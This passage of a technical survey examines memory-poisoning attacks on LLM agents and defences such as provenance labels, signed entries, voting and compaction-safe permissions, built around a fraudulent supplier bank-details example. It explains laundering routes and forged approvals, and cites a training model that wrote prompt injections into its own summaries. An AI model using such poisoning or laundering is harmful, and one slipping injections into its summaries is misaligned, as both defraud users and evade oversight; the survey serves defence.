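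Pandey tested this on long conversations with planted false content, comparing it with MMA, a defence that acts only at retrieval. The share of planted items that got into memory fell from 100% with MMA to 0.4%, though this overstates the advantage because MMA doesn't try to stop writes. The share of attacks that contaminated retrieval fell from 15.8% to none observed, with an upper bound of 0.2%. However, the score for completing legitimate tasks under attack also fell sharply, from 0.655 to 0.418. The abstract of *Before It Persists* gives these scores as 0.642 and 0.460. RSum, another method in the comparison, scored 0.410 on legitimate tasks, with 0.4% of planted items saved and 0.8% retrieval contamination. Because RSum's results are so similar, they give little reason to credit the belief rule in particular.

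A variant for web browsing, BrowseGuard, blocked all 388 attempts to overwrite an answer. Its task score was nearly the same under attack (0.155) as without one (0.160), but both scores are low. On a wider set of five attacks, an extended version reduced successful writes from 25.5% to 3.7%. Retrieval attacks still succeeded 36.9% of the time, down from 56.4%, and Pandey reports that the score on legitimate tasks fell by about half, from 0.198 to 0.095.

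Independence is the hardest of SAGE-Mem's three conditions to establish. Five agents may repeat a claim because each discovered it, or because all five copied one stale note. GovMem, the system described in *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026), groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event so that they don't count as separate votes. If three websites had copied the same fraudulent notice about the supplier, they would count as one source. GovMem then looks for counterevidence and promotes the item, rejects it or sends it to a person.

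On 120 candidate memories from the team's own project, about 1 in 31 of GovMem's promotions was wrong, compared with 39 in 105 for a rule that checked only source and scope. But GovMem sent 69% of candidates to a person and promoted only 45% of the valid ones by itself. A simpler policy did better by sending every candidate without independent support to a person and applying the source-and-scope rule to the rest. Its error rate was almost the same as GovMem's, but it promoted 88% of valid candidates and sent 49% for review.

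### Claims stored as claims

Spencer's *Ground Truth First* tests a way to keep third parties' statements without treating them as facts. One of its memory stores is a graph of people, things and the labelled links between them. The graph can hold a third party's statement only as a claim, with the claimant named as its source. The supplier note would become "this web page claims that the supplier's account number is X", and the supplier's own entry would keep the old number.

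The test used invented chat and email histories for 14 fictional users. Each history had one question testing whether the agent would state a planted claim as fact, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each question three times. With the graph, it stated the planted claim as fact in none of the 42 trials. The 42 trials cover only 14 separate attacks, because each question was repeated. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 14 independent tests is (1 − *p*)¹⁴, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 19%. The test therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly one in five. Spencer calls even this bound optimistic, because the questions came from related templates and none of the planted attacks adapted to the defence.

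The graph may not be the reason for the improvement. An agent that read the full, unedited history also made no unsupported assertions in 42 trials, while two stores that rewrote the history as plain notes each failed on 2 of the 14 questions. Spencer attributes this difference to the notes losing the record of who wrote each email, which the full history kept. This is plausible, but a difference between none and two in 14 could easily be due to chance.

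Spencer also tried six hostile emails of increasing plausibility. The graph led to no false assertions, while a plain store accepted three of the emails, including one that resembled an invoice and one that impersonated a known contact. Another rule held payment demands regardless of the apparent sender. It stopped a wire transfer request forged to look as if it came from a known correspondent, but left a relative's message about a change of venue usable. A similar rule for bank details would hold the supplier note even if it had come from the supplier's real email address.

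One planted claim got past the separation because the record of events noted that the user had "received an auto-renewal notice at $890". A log entry about the agent reading a page with new bank details could leak the account number in the same way. Strict separation also loses true information. When Spencer gave a model the entire history and tested it on 220 generated questions, the model failed on five because it would not assert facts whose only evidence came from a third party.

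### Queues for human review

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* recommends blocking and logging clearly harmful inputs, and sending ambiguous ones to a quarantine queue for human review. Each queued item carries the agent's ID, the session ID, the time and the source. The advice covers user input, tool outputs, messages from other agents and summaries of existing memory. It also recommends counting how many items pass, fail or enter quarantine, setting an alarm for unusual rejection rates, and reviewing the queue regularly to find new attack patterns.

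The agent can continue working while an item waits. However, AWS sets no deadline for the review and no default for unread items, so an item that nobody reviews stays blocked. If the supplier really has changed banks, the purchasing agent will keep using the old account. Queues can also grow quickly. At GovMem's review rate, an agent that proposed 100 memories a day would create 69 reviews a day, and a reviewer who managed 40 a day would be 580 behind after 20 days.

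Careful reviewers may also disagree. Qi and colleagues had two people review 133 high-impact candidates from coding agents, and the two reviewers chose the same outcome for only 58.6%. Most disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate or keep it for review. After settling their differences, the reviewers judged none of the 133 safe to promote automatically, not even the 11 that the system's own check had passed.

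An overloaded reviewer may instead approve nearly everything. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Over time, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. The pattern of reviewers' comments points more towards habituation than better code, though better code could explain part of the rise. The study suggests rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found problems with user review in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompts did not make clear what an action would do to the user's files; some had both problems. Neither study looked at memory queues, but the same pressures apply to them.

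Reviewers can decide faster if they see exactly what would change. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, shows a reviewer how the proposed memory differs from the current one and saves the change only after approval. For the supplier note, the reviewer would see the old and new account numbers together, but would still have to call the supplier to find out whether the change is genuine.

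### What a waiting period cannot do

A delay helps only if someone uses the time to learn more about the content. The supplier note has the same wording and source after a week in quarantine as on the day it arrived, so releasing it on a timer only postpones the fraud.

Dormant poison makes this worse because it causes no trouble during the wait, so an uneventful week is no evidence that a memory is safe. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes such an attack, in which outside content plants a false memory about the user. The tool-based attack in Zang and colleagues' tests was also of this type, and quarantine by source nearly eliminated it, so a condition based on origin can stop attacks that a timer would miss.

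Holding can help somewhat against an attack split over several entries, because later fragments may arrive while the first is still waiting. If the notes about the supplier's second office, its invoices and its bank account are all in the queue at once, a reviewer can read them together. An attacker can prevent this by waiting longer than the holding period between notes.

The default action when a hold expires therefore matters more than the length of the hold. Automatic release lets unchecked content through when the queue is neglected, and automatic rejection discards genuine updates. Xu and colleagues' design avoids both by keeping an expired item hidden but still eligible for a later check. The firm could hold the supplier note without a release timer until an employee has confirmed the account through a telephone number already on file. Until then, the note should not be able to authorise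 a payment.

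## Recording where content came from

When the agent's software saves the unconfirmed supplier note, it has to record that the note came from a web page. Without that record, the software can't enforce a rule weeks later that stops the note from authorising a payment.

### The supplier note's record

Designs differ in detail, but a fairly full provenance record for the note would hold the following.

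| Field | What it records | The supplier note |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The saved text | The supplier's new account number |
| Source | The page, file, message or person it came from | The web page's address |
| Channel | The route by which it reached the agent | The browsing tool |
| Writer | The agent or account that saved it | The purchasing agent, in an employee's session |
| Time | When the software saved it | The date and time of the save |
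| Parent items | What it derives from | The page and the employee's question about the delivery |
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the text | Changes if anyone alters a digit |
| Version | Its revision number and what it replaces | First version, replacing nothing |
| Origin label | A trust level set from the channel | Untrusted |
| Signature | Proof that nobody has changed the signed fields | Made by the memory service |

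The model supplies only the content. The surrounding software fills in the other fields, because it fetched the page, opened the session and can read the clock. If the model filled in the source field, a fraudulent page might get it to write "verified supplier record". The software cannot see which passage the model relied on, but it can list everything the model had read as parents. That list may include too many parents, but it should not miss any.

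*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), which also carries labels through rewriting, adds a hash of the whole prompt the model was processing at the time. An investigator with a saved copy of the prompt can then confirm what the agent had read. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample record, as an untested illustration, that includes an expiry date and the identifier of the tool call that produced the content. In the sample, an agent has saved a user's preference for a testing tool. The sample labels this content "trusted", although it came from a tool that reads files. That label is doubtful because a file in the user's workspace may have come from a stranger's code repository.

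### Labels follow the channel

Software can identify an item's channel as soon as the item arrives, but checking whether the item is true may require asking someone. Aegis, the memory layer that Karunanidhi tested, classifies user turns and system configuration as internal or privileged, and tool output, web content and other agents' writes as untrusted. These labels are based on where an item came from, and an item with any of them may be true or false.

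Aegis also stops writers from promoting themselves. A writer may mark an item as less trusted than its own level, but never as more trusted. Together with the channel, this gives

label = min(level claimed, writer's level, channel's level).

Output from an outside tool is labeled "untrusted" even if the tool marks it as system configuration. The software needs the channel's trust level because the firm's own agent, which may have a high trust level, writes the supplier note. If the software checked only who called the save command, the account number from the web page would enter memory as internal information.

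### How SMSR signs and checks entries

A provenance label offers no protection if an attacker can edit it or insert a record with a more trusted label. *SMSR* (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval; Sharma, 2026) uses a cryptographic tag to address inserted records.

1. When the agent saves an entry, a signing service on the server combines the text, the session's identifier and the time. It computes a tag from them using a secret key. This type of tag is called an HMAC, and only someone with the key can compute it.
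2. The store keeps the tag with the entry.
3. When the agent searches its memory, the software recomputes each tag and drops any entry whose tag is missing or wrong.

An attacker without the key has at most a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing a valid tag, so the check stops someone who can add rows to the database, for instance through misconfigured cloud storage, but cannot use the signing service. It might also have caught MemoryTrap, in which an installation script overwrote an agent's memory files. But the script ran with the user's permissions, so a key kept among the user's files would not have been safe.

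SMSR's tag shows only that the entry went through the official save path, as the supplier note did. It does not cover the source, the channel or the parent items.

### The vote and what the certificate promises

SMSR adds a vote to handle hostile entries that have valid tags. It retrieves the *m* verified entries that best match the question, draws *k* of them at random, and has the model answer from those alone. It repeats the draw and the answer *n* times. A second model judges each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the agent returns an answer with the most common verdict.

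The certificate is an upper limit on the chance of a malicious result. If *t* of the *m* retrieved entries are hostile, the chance that one draw contains none of them is

*p* = C(*m* − *t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every draw containing a hostile entry produces a malicious answer. The limit δ is then the chance that more than half of the draws contain one:

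δ = Σ C(*n*, *i*) (1 − *p*)ⁱ *p*ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every *i* greater than *n*/2.

With one hostile entry among 20 retrieved entries and five draws of five entries, *p* is 0.75 and δ is 10.4%. δ rises to 40.2% with two hostile entries and 68.4% with three. Keeping δ at or below 10% requires 21 retrieved entries if one is hostile, 39 if two are and 57 if three are.

The proof has a gap because it assumes that a malicious result needs more than half of the votes, but the algorithm chooses the most common of three verdicts. Five draws can split into two malicious, two correct and one that is neither, and the limit holds only if such ties never go to the malicious answer.

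A true entry has the same odds of being drawn as a false one. If a single memory holds the supplier's real account number, it appears in at least three of the five draws only about 10% of the time, so the agent would usually fail to answer. The vote also needs a judge that can recognise a malicious answer, and a firm whose judge could tell the real account number from the false one would have little need for a vote.

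### The impossibility theorem

Sharma also presents a proof that filtering on content alone cannot give such a guarantee. The proof covers filters that are deterministic (the same input always gives the same result) and that use only the memory's text and the user's question to decide whether the model may see the memory. It assumes that for any question and any similarity threshold, some fluent text has an embedding at least that similar to the question's. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that a search uses to compare texts by meaning. Under this assumption, an attacker with unlimited attempts can always find a false memory that the filter admits, so the filter cannot guarantee any limit below 100%.

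In the proof, the attacker builds the memory by writing a long, fluent passage on the question's subject and adding a short false claim. Because the claim is a small part of the passage, it barely changes the embedding, and the passage stays above the threshold.

This argument covers only filters that apply a similarity threshold, although the theorem is stated for every deterministic content filter. The theorem is too broad as stated, because a filter that rejects everything is deterministic and lets no attack through. It needs a condition that the filter must admit useful memories. With that condition, the theorem can be proved more simply and without embeddings, because the same sentence can be true of one user and false of another.

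Sharma concludes that a provenance mechanism at write time is necessary. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it does not cover filters that compare memories with one another, consult an outside record or use randomness, as SMSR's own vote does.

### SMSR's test results

Sharma tested the design on 15 questions about the policies of an invented company, such as how much an employee may spend without approval. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the agent and the judge. In the table, "signed" entries are hostile entries that a legitimate user wrote through the normal path.

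| Hostile entries | Defence | Attack success rate | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned, one or three | None | 93–100% | – |
| Unsigned, one or three | Keyword, entropy and anomaly filters | 87–100% | – |
| Unsigned, one or three | Tags | 0% | – |
| Signed, one or three | Tags | 93–100% | – |
| Signed, one among 11 | Tags and vote | 37.8% | 41.5% |
| Signed, two among 12 | Tags and vote | 80.0% | 81.2% |
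| Signed, three among 13 | Tags and vote | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| Signed, one among 20 | Tags and vote | 8.0% | 10.4% |

The tags work as designed, but they do nothing against signed entries. In a more realistic test, an attacker only talked to the agent, which wrote the poison into memory itself and signed it. The poison was retrieved every time. The attack succeeded in 65.3% of 150 trials without a defence and 5.3% with SMSR, and the vote accounted for the entire reduction.

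In the results for the vote, an answer marked "neither" counts as a failed attack, so a low attack success rate does not mean that the agent gave the right answer. When the attacker reworded the hostile entries, the attack success rates in the small store were 43.1%, 83.1% and 96.2% for one, two and three entries, all slightly above the certified limits. Sharma attributes this to a tight limit and sampling error, but ties that went to the malicious answer could have the same effect. Each rate comes from 450 trials, but these are 30 repetitions of the same 15 questions, so they are weaker evidence than 450 different questions would be.

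Sharma also ran a defence modelled on A-MemGuard, which compares an answer based on memory with one from the model's general knowledge. It let through 3.8% of attacks in the 20-entry setting but has no certificate. Sharma calls the two defences comparable, though SMSR let through about twice the share of attacks. SMSR's vote also needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and accuracy on harmless questions fell from 90% to 85%.

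### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature on the supplier note would not show that the account number was correct, or that whoever supplied it was honest or had authority. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested a similar tag on agents that could delete files. The check rejected all 750 records that were unsigned, altered, expired, reused or signed with the wrong key. A fixed calculation decided each case before any model ran, so the result shows that the code works but does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts. In another test, the software had signed tool output that asked for a deletion. Those records passed the check, and the agents tried to delete files in 105 of 150 trials. A separate control on the delete command blocked every attempt.

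An attacker may also control the channel. If a fraudster takes over the supplier's mailbox, a message with false bank details arrives from the right address, and the record of its origin is correct. Similarly, Ouyang and Hou treat even audited tools as only semi-trusted because a genuine tool can return text that an attacker influenced. Signing memory entries also does not protect every route to the model. Leong points out that fake tool output can bypass memory.

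Signatures on individual entries cannot reveal that an entry is missing. If an attacker deleted the verified account number, only the false one would remain, and every remaining signature would still be valid. Ouyang and Hou record each entry in an append-only log, where a deletion leaves a signed record. Neither this approach nor signed memory is new. *MutMem* (2026), another signed-memory design, counts signatures and tamper-evident provenance structures as prior art.

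Keys and clocks cause practical problems too. Sharma recommends replacing the secret key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates all earlier memories. A firm could re-sign the old entries with the new key, but it would have to check each one against the old key first to avoid signing planted entries. Leong's freshness check initially accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because its calculated age was negative. The corrected check still rejects anything older than five minutes, a limit far too short for memories that an agent recalls weeks later.

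### Wrong labels, mixed items and shared memories

Channel labels are reliable only if the list assigns each channel to the right trust level. If the firm's software passes incoming emails to the agent as user messages, anyone who can email the firm gets a user's level of trust. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found cause a similar error even when the list is correct, because the hidden prompt reaches the assistant as though the user had typed it. Text that a user pastes from a web page causes the same problem. Where the software can detect a pre-filled prompt or a paste, it can limit the damage by recording it as its own channel.

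Labels can also assign too little trust, for instance if the firm classes a supplier's official ordering site with the rest of the web. In one of Leong's tests, filtering by source label cut attack success from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every harmless request from a user or a tool for a privileged action.

Some items have several sources. For example, an agent might save one note containing a delivery date from the firm's order system and an account number from a web page. If the note has only one trust label, it must be the lower of the two, so the delivery date is trusted less than it should be. If the software stores the two facts as separate entries, each keeps its own source and label. This works only while the facts can be separated, and the record of a conclusion drawn from both must still list both.

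When several agents write to one memory, the record must also show which agent wrote each entry. SMSR's tag cannot prove this to someone else, because every holder of the shared key can produce the same tag. Sharma leaves signing across several agents to future work. In Ouyang and Hou's design, each writer signs with a private key, and the software checks signatures against a register of public keys. Each name can be added to the register only once, because an attacker who could replace a writer's key unnoticed could sign entries in that writer's name.

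A valid signature shows which agent wrote an entry, but not where that agent got the content. Suppose a research agent reads the fraudulent web page and saves the account number to shared memory under its own signature. If the purchasing agent's software trusts everything the research agent signs, it will trust the account number too. Aegis avoids this by labelling all other agents' writes untrusted, but that also downgrades what the research agent read in the firm's verified records. To distinguish content from the web page from content in those records, each entry in shared memory has to include the research agent's sources as well as its name.

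## How origin labels are lost when an agent rewrites content

A source record can also disappear when only one agent is involved. Suppose the purchasing agent rereads its note about the supplier's new bank details, summarises the week's work and saves the summary as a new memory. If the software labels the summary by its writer, the firm's own agent, the record no longer shows that the account number came from a web page, and the number looks like internal knowledge. Habler calls this loss of an untrusted label trust laundering.

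### Three laundering routes

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three routes.

- **Self-summary.** The agent rewrites untrusted content in its own words. The new entry reads like an ordinary note and has lost its link to the source.
- **Trusted-tool echo.** A tool that the firm trusts returns content that an attacker supplied. For example, the agent passes the false account number to the firm's form-filling tool, and the completed payment form comes back with the tool's trusted label.
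- **Manufactured corroboration.** An attacker plants the same claim in several places, and a system that counts matching entries treats the copies as agreement.

The first two can happen during the agent's normal work, with no further action by the attacker.

### Malleability and its repair

Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise the authority that the defence gives an item without the consent of the user or a trusted source. Let D(x) be the label that the defence gives item x, on the scale untrusted < agent < trusted, and let τ be any series of laundering steps. The defence is malleable if, for some x and τ,

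D(τ(x)) > D(x).

A labelling scheme D is non-malleable if rewriting content never raises its trust level, that is, if D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x) for every piece of content x and every rewrite τ. Labelling content by who wrote it is malleable, because a web page is labelled "untrusted" but the agent's summary of that page gets the more trusted label "agent".

The repair keeps the channel labels and applies Biba's low-water-mark rule to each item, so a derived item gets the least trusted label among its inputs. The weekly summary would then be as untrusted as the web page.

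The software usually can't inspect what happens inside a tool, so Louck applies the rule at the tool-call boundary. A tool's output gets the least trusted label among the arguments and memories passed into the call. The output counts as trusted only if the tool is on a list of authoritative sources and all its inputs are trusted. The completed payment form would be untrusted because it contains an untrusted account number. An attacker also gains nothing by repeating an untrusted claim, since copies add no authority. Only independent trusted sources, or the user's approval of the specific action, can raise the claim's authority.

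Origin labels have to be stored outside the text that the agent rewrites. Louck tested this on Mem0, a memory framework that uses a language model to extract and merge facts as it saves them. The labels survived because the monitoring software kept its own record. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without the defence and in none with it, and both versions allowed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions.

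The boundary rule has a gap because an agent can piece together an account number from several fragments in its context without calling a tool. Listing everything in the context as a parent item would close the gap but make many more items untrusted.

### What the formal results establish

Louck states three results about when an untrusted item can cause a consequential action, meaning one with outside effects, such as a payment.

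- **Insufficiency:** a gate that decides from an item's content, or from a derivation link that rewriting can break, can be laundered into allowing the action.
- **Necessity:** without origin labels set at write time, an untrusted item can cause the action.
- **Sufficiency:** the action stays blocked if authority follows origin and rises only through enough independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that action.

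A model checker tested these claims by exploring every reachable state of a simplified system with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. The sufficiency result held in all 3,270 states.

To extend that result to larger systems, Louck uses an inductive invariant, a condition that remains true after any step if it was true before. The checker confirmed this for the small model. Louck then argues by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference. For example, paraphrasing an entry changes its text and its derivation link, but the gate reads neither, so its decision stays the same. A fully mechanised proof for systems of any size remains future work.

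The insufficiency and necessity results are worded more broadly than the checks support. The checker found a failing sequence (write an untrusted item, paraphrase it, act on it) for the rules built into the model, but this doesn't prove that every content-based rule fails. Like Sharma's theorem, the insufficiency result also needs the condition that the gate allows useful actions. The necessity result shows that Louck's design fails without origin labels, but another design might not need them. The sufficiency result is the most useful of the three, though it depends on every channel having the correct label.

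### The benchmark over eight models

Louck compared five rules for deciding whether a memory may lead to an action, using scenarios from 12 fields such as finance, procurement and healthcare. The eight models included GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced. Louck ran each model 24 times on the direct attack and 24 times on each of the three laundering routes. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with laundering results averaged across routes.

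| Defence | Basis for its decision | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content scoring | How harmless the text looks and how many entries agree | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | Derivation links that survive rewriting | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Single-session control | Trust tracked within a session, with stored memory assumed clean | 84% | 68% | 100% |
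| Origin binding | The item's original channel | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Lineage stopped manufactured corroboration but failed against self-summary and tool echo. If manufactured corroboration never succeeds and the other two attacks succeed about as often as they do with no defense, the average success rate is about 45%, so lineage gave almost no protection against those two.

The main objection is that Louck built all the baselines. The lineage rule treats unclear ancestry as trusted, and the laundering attack works by making ancestry unclear, so the rule was bound to fail. The single-session rule is modelled on CaMeL and Fides, two systems that track trusted and untrusted data while an agent works. Louck configured it to treat all retrieved memory as trusted, so it matches the undefended agent in every column. A version that labelled retrieved memory as untrusted could have performed very differently.

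Origin binding's 0% is also more a product of its design than an empirical finding. The language model decides only whether to attempt the action, and a fixed rule then allows or blocks it. If the labels are correct, the result will be zero for any model, which Louck acknowledges by calling it a structural consequence.

Two further tests, each on three models, partly address the objection about baselines. In the first, a stricter lineage rule refused any item with unclear ancestry. The success rate of attacks through self-summary fell from 78% to 0%, but attacks through tool echo still succeeded 74% of the time, and the rule blocked every legitimate action with unclear ancestry. In the second, a language model scored each memory for signs of malice, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked it. At a setting that allowed every legitimate action, 25.9% of laundered attacks got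 through, and stopping all of them required blocking every action.

Louck also reproduced four attacks published by other researchers. The attacks succeeded in 38.2% of runs without a defence, 19.6% with lineage, 12.0% with the language model judge and none with origin binding.

### Tracing influence through several rewrites

Louck's lineage rule imitates MemLineage, the signed-memory system from Ouyang and Hou, but the benchmark didn't run MemLineage itself. Ouyang and Hou describe laundering as a "chain-of-custody problem" and try to trace how much each earlier entry influenced a new one.

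When the agent saves an entry, MemLineage links it to the entries the agent had retrieved and gives each link a weight. The weights can be uniform, assigned by a second language model, or taken from the attention values of the agent's model, which requires access to that model's internals. A link is strong if its weight reaches a set threshold. MemLineage labels an entry "derived-untrusted" if a chain of strong links connects it to an outside source. The agent can still recall the entry, but MemLineage blocks sensitive tool calls that rely on it.

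The threshold has to allow for repeated rewriting. In one test, Ouyang and Hou assumed that estimated influence fades at each step, so that

weight of link K = 0.9 × 0.7ᴷ⁻¹.

The first link then has a weight of 0.9, the fourth about 0.31 and the fifth about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, the untrusted label survives four rewrites and is lost at the fifth. Ouyang and Hou conclude that a system that allows five rewrites needs a threshold of 0.10 or lower.

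MemLineage was first tested against three types of attack in a scripted setting without a live model. All three succeeded without a defence, signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all three. The next test used six banking cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents facing hostile tool output. With the default attack, the undefended agent failed in only one case. With an agent set up to be unusually vulnerable to tool output, attacks succeeded in all six cases without a defence and with signatures alone, but in none with MemLineage. Even if the six cases were independent, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 39%.

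Louck objects that the judge assigning the weights can miss a link and leave the entry trusted. The objection is fair for any system that estimates influence, because one underweighted link breaks the chain. But Ouyang and Hou treat even audited tools as only semi-trusted, so Louck's tool-echo figure is not a good estimate of how MemLineage would perform.

### Limiting authority claim by claim

To avoid marking down the reliable facts in a mixed entry, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, apply the least-trusted rule to each claim separately. They call their design a Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, and its central rule is non-amplification, meaning that a summary may preserve information but may not raise its authority:

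authority(claim) ≤ min(authority of each source supporting that claim).

The authority levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. In the earlier note that mixed a delivery date from the order system with an account number from a web page, the date can keep the trusted-tool level while the account number stays external. Only a recorded approval can raise a claim's level, and it must match the user, the target, the type of action and its scope.

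When the agent proposes a payment, the firewall looks for the memories that support it. It uses memory identifiers if the agent supplies them. Otherwise it compares details in the proposed call, such as the account number, with those in the memory records. If several memories match, it uses the least trusted one, so an unrelated memory that the user confirmed can't justify a payment to the fraudulent account. The firewall requires user-confirmed support for payments, other outside effects and changes to credentials.

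Xu, Xiao and colleagues measured laundering separately from harmful actions. On AgentDojo tasks where the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories, 8.3% of attacks led to the harmful action, but 99.0% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or something similar.

They also tested where the protection has to act, using invented tasks and the same model. Filtering memories after summarisation left attack success at 86.7%, the same as with no defence, because summarisation had already removed the source information. Writing the source into the memory's text, with no check before the action, resulted in 96.7% attack success. The full firewall stopped every attack and allowed every confirmed action.

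This perfect result is little evidence of how the firewall handles difficult cases. The legitimate tasks all came with a recorded confirmation and the attacks did not, so a rule that reads the confirmation field was almost certain to separate them. In a more useful test with damaged records, 8.8% of attacks succeeded when 10% of confirmations were forged, and 11.2% succeeded when 10% of actions had their risk labels wrongly lowered. The firewall is therefore only as reliable as the software that records approvals and risk levels.

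### When a summary replaces the session

Compaction puts origin labels at particular risk because it rewrites tool results, web pages and the user's instructions into one summary that replaces the earlier messages.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested the compaction code and prompts of nine open-source coding agents. Agents normally store a conversation as separate messages, each with a field that shows whether it came from the user or a tool. Five agents turned these messages into one block of plain text before summarising them, and the other four kept the fields. Dabirsiaghi planted a false approval in a tool result and ran each agent's compaction 15 times across three models. The summaries recorded the approval as the user's own in 87–100% of runs for the agents that used plain text, and in none for those that kept the fields.

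The tests used the same models and planted approval throughout, so the most likely cause is the way the software passes the conversation to the summariser. However, the tests used staged conversations and, for most agents, ran only the compaction components. In six live sessions with one of the plain-text agents, the agent first refused to run the attacker's command, then ran it after compaction in three. In five comparison sessions without the false approval, it never ran the command after compaction. Further compaction doesn't necessarily remove the error. In 18 test chains with the same agent's prompt, the result was the same after five rounds of compaction as after one.

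A prompt telling the summariser to ignore hostile instructions helped only a little. On a plain-text version of the conversation, it cut laundering from 53% to 46% with an Anthropic model, from 83% to 62% with an OpenAI model and from 86% to 60% with a Zhipu model. A code check that compared each statement the summary attributed to the user with the user's actual messages did better, catching 77% of laundered approvals and wrongly demoting 2% of legitimate statements. Requiring an exact match caught nearly everything, but demoted 72–100% of legitimate content because good summaries paraphrase. Keeping the message fields intact prevents this problem from arising.

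Those fields protect only the summariser's input, and the finished summary also needs a correct label. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Both products inserted the summary as a user message every time. Codex was one of the four agents with no laundering in Dabirsiaghi's test, so an agent can keep roles separate while summarising and still give the summary the user's authority.

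This matters for software that uses the user's request to decide what an agent may do. Fei and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, on a rent payment. The user gave the landlord's account number, and the agent then read a notice containing an attacker's account number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent based its rules on the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with GPT-4o writing the rules and 59% with GPT-5.5. It never allowed that payment when it based the rules on the user's own messages.

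Progent's own integrations set the rules once per session, but in this test Fei and colleagues set new rules for each request. They did this because fixed rules let the agent complete only 7 of 60 second tasks, compared with 41 of 60 when the rules were updated. The percentages therefore describe a modified version of Progent.

Better summaries solve only part of the problem. Two newer models marked the planted account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it when it came with an instruction. They mostly left it unmarked when it appeared as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that explains why. For any system that sees only text, with no record of who wrote each part,

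P(accept genuine) − P(accept forged) ≤ TV.

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how distinguishable genuine and forged records are. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If TV is 0.2 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 75% of forged ones. If forged records look exactly like genuine ones, the system accepts both equally often, as a text-only screen does with single memory entries.

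In Fei and colleagues' repair, the agent reads the summary, but the permission system receives only the user's messages, which the software tags on arrival and carries unchanged through compaction. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the permission system blocks all actions. No attack succeeded in 40 hostile test cases while the agent worked from the summary. With the summary supplied as a tool result, the agent completed 19 user tasks, compared with 18 without the new check.

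The repair protects only what the user has stated. If an employee tells the purchasing agent to "pay the supplier's invoice", the agent has to get the account number from the firm's records and its own memory, so the source of those records still needs checking. A summary can also go wrong without an outside attacker. Fei and colleagues cite an OpenAI report from September 2026 about a model in training that wrote prompt injections into its own compaction summaries.

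### When nearly everything ends up untrusted

The drawback of Biba's variant, that levels only fall, applies to the least-trusted rule too. It can make too much content untrusted, a problem called over-tainting. If a share *q* of memories is untrusted and the agent draws on *n* of them at random for a new note, the chance that the note becomes untrusted is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 10% of memories are untrusted and the context contains 15 memories, the chance that at least one of them is untrusted is 79%. If later notes draw in the same way on notes written from such contexts, almost all of the later notes will be untrusted. However, agents don't read memories at random, since an agent working on one supplier may read mostly verified records.

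Tool calls can make this worse. Suppose an employee forwards an outside email, and the agent uses the supplier's name from it to look up the verified account number. The name came from an untrusted source, so under Louck's rule the account number is untrusted too, even if it is correct. The agent could avoid this by searching with a supplier number from a trusted record instead, if it has one.

Louck's benchmark doesn't measure how often such problems occur. Its 100% figure for legitimate actions covers only actions supported by two trusted sources, and Louck leaves it to future work to measure how often routine actions have that support. If an action lacks it, the user has to approve the action. A phone call is reasonable for a change of bank details, but employees who had to approve every routine order would soon do so without looking.

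Xu, Xiao and colleagues tested their firewall with 20% of source information missing. It still stopped every attack, but the share of legitimate actions it allowed fell to 81.4%. With 20 irrelevant memories added, the firewall allowed 79.4% of confirmed actions when the search returned ten memories and 99.0% when it returned 20. The ten-memory search sometimes missed the memory containing the user's confirmation, so the firewall treated the action as unconfirmed.

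Designers can reduce over-tainting by counting fewer items as inputs, but this makes laundering easier. In MemLineage, a threshold of 0.10 keeps the untrusted label through more rewrites but marks notes untrusted because of sources that barely influenced them. Labelling each claim is a better compromise when facts can be separated, as with the delivery date and the account number. It helps less with a conclusion such as "this supplier offers the best value", which may depend on both verified invoices and unverified web reviews. The agent can still use that conclusion to advise an employee, but under the least-trusted rule it can't place the order based on it alone.

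## When untrusted content may be promoted or acted on

An agent that never acted on outside information would be safe but not very useful, because suppliers do change banks and often announce it on the web or by email. A firm therefore needs a way to promote content, meaning to move it from untrusted or provisional status to trusted use. How strict this process should be depends on how the content will be used, since a false account number does less harm in an answer that names its source than in a payment.

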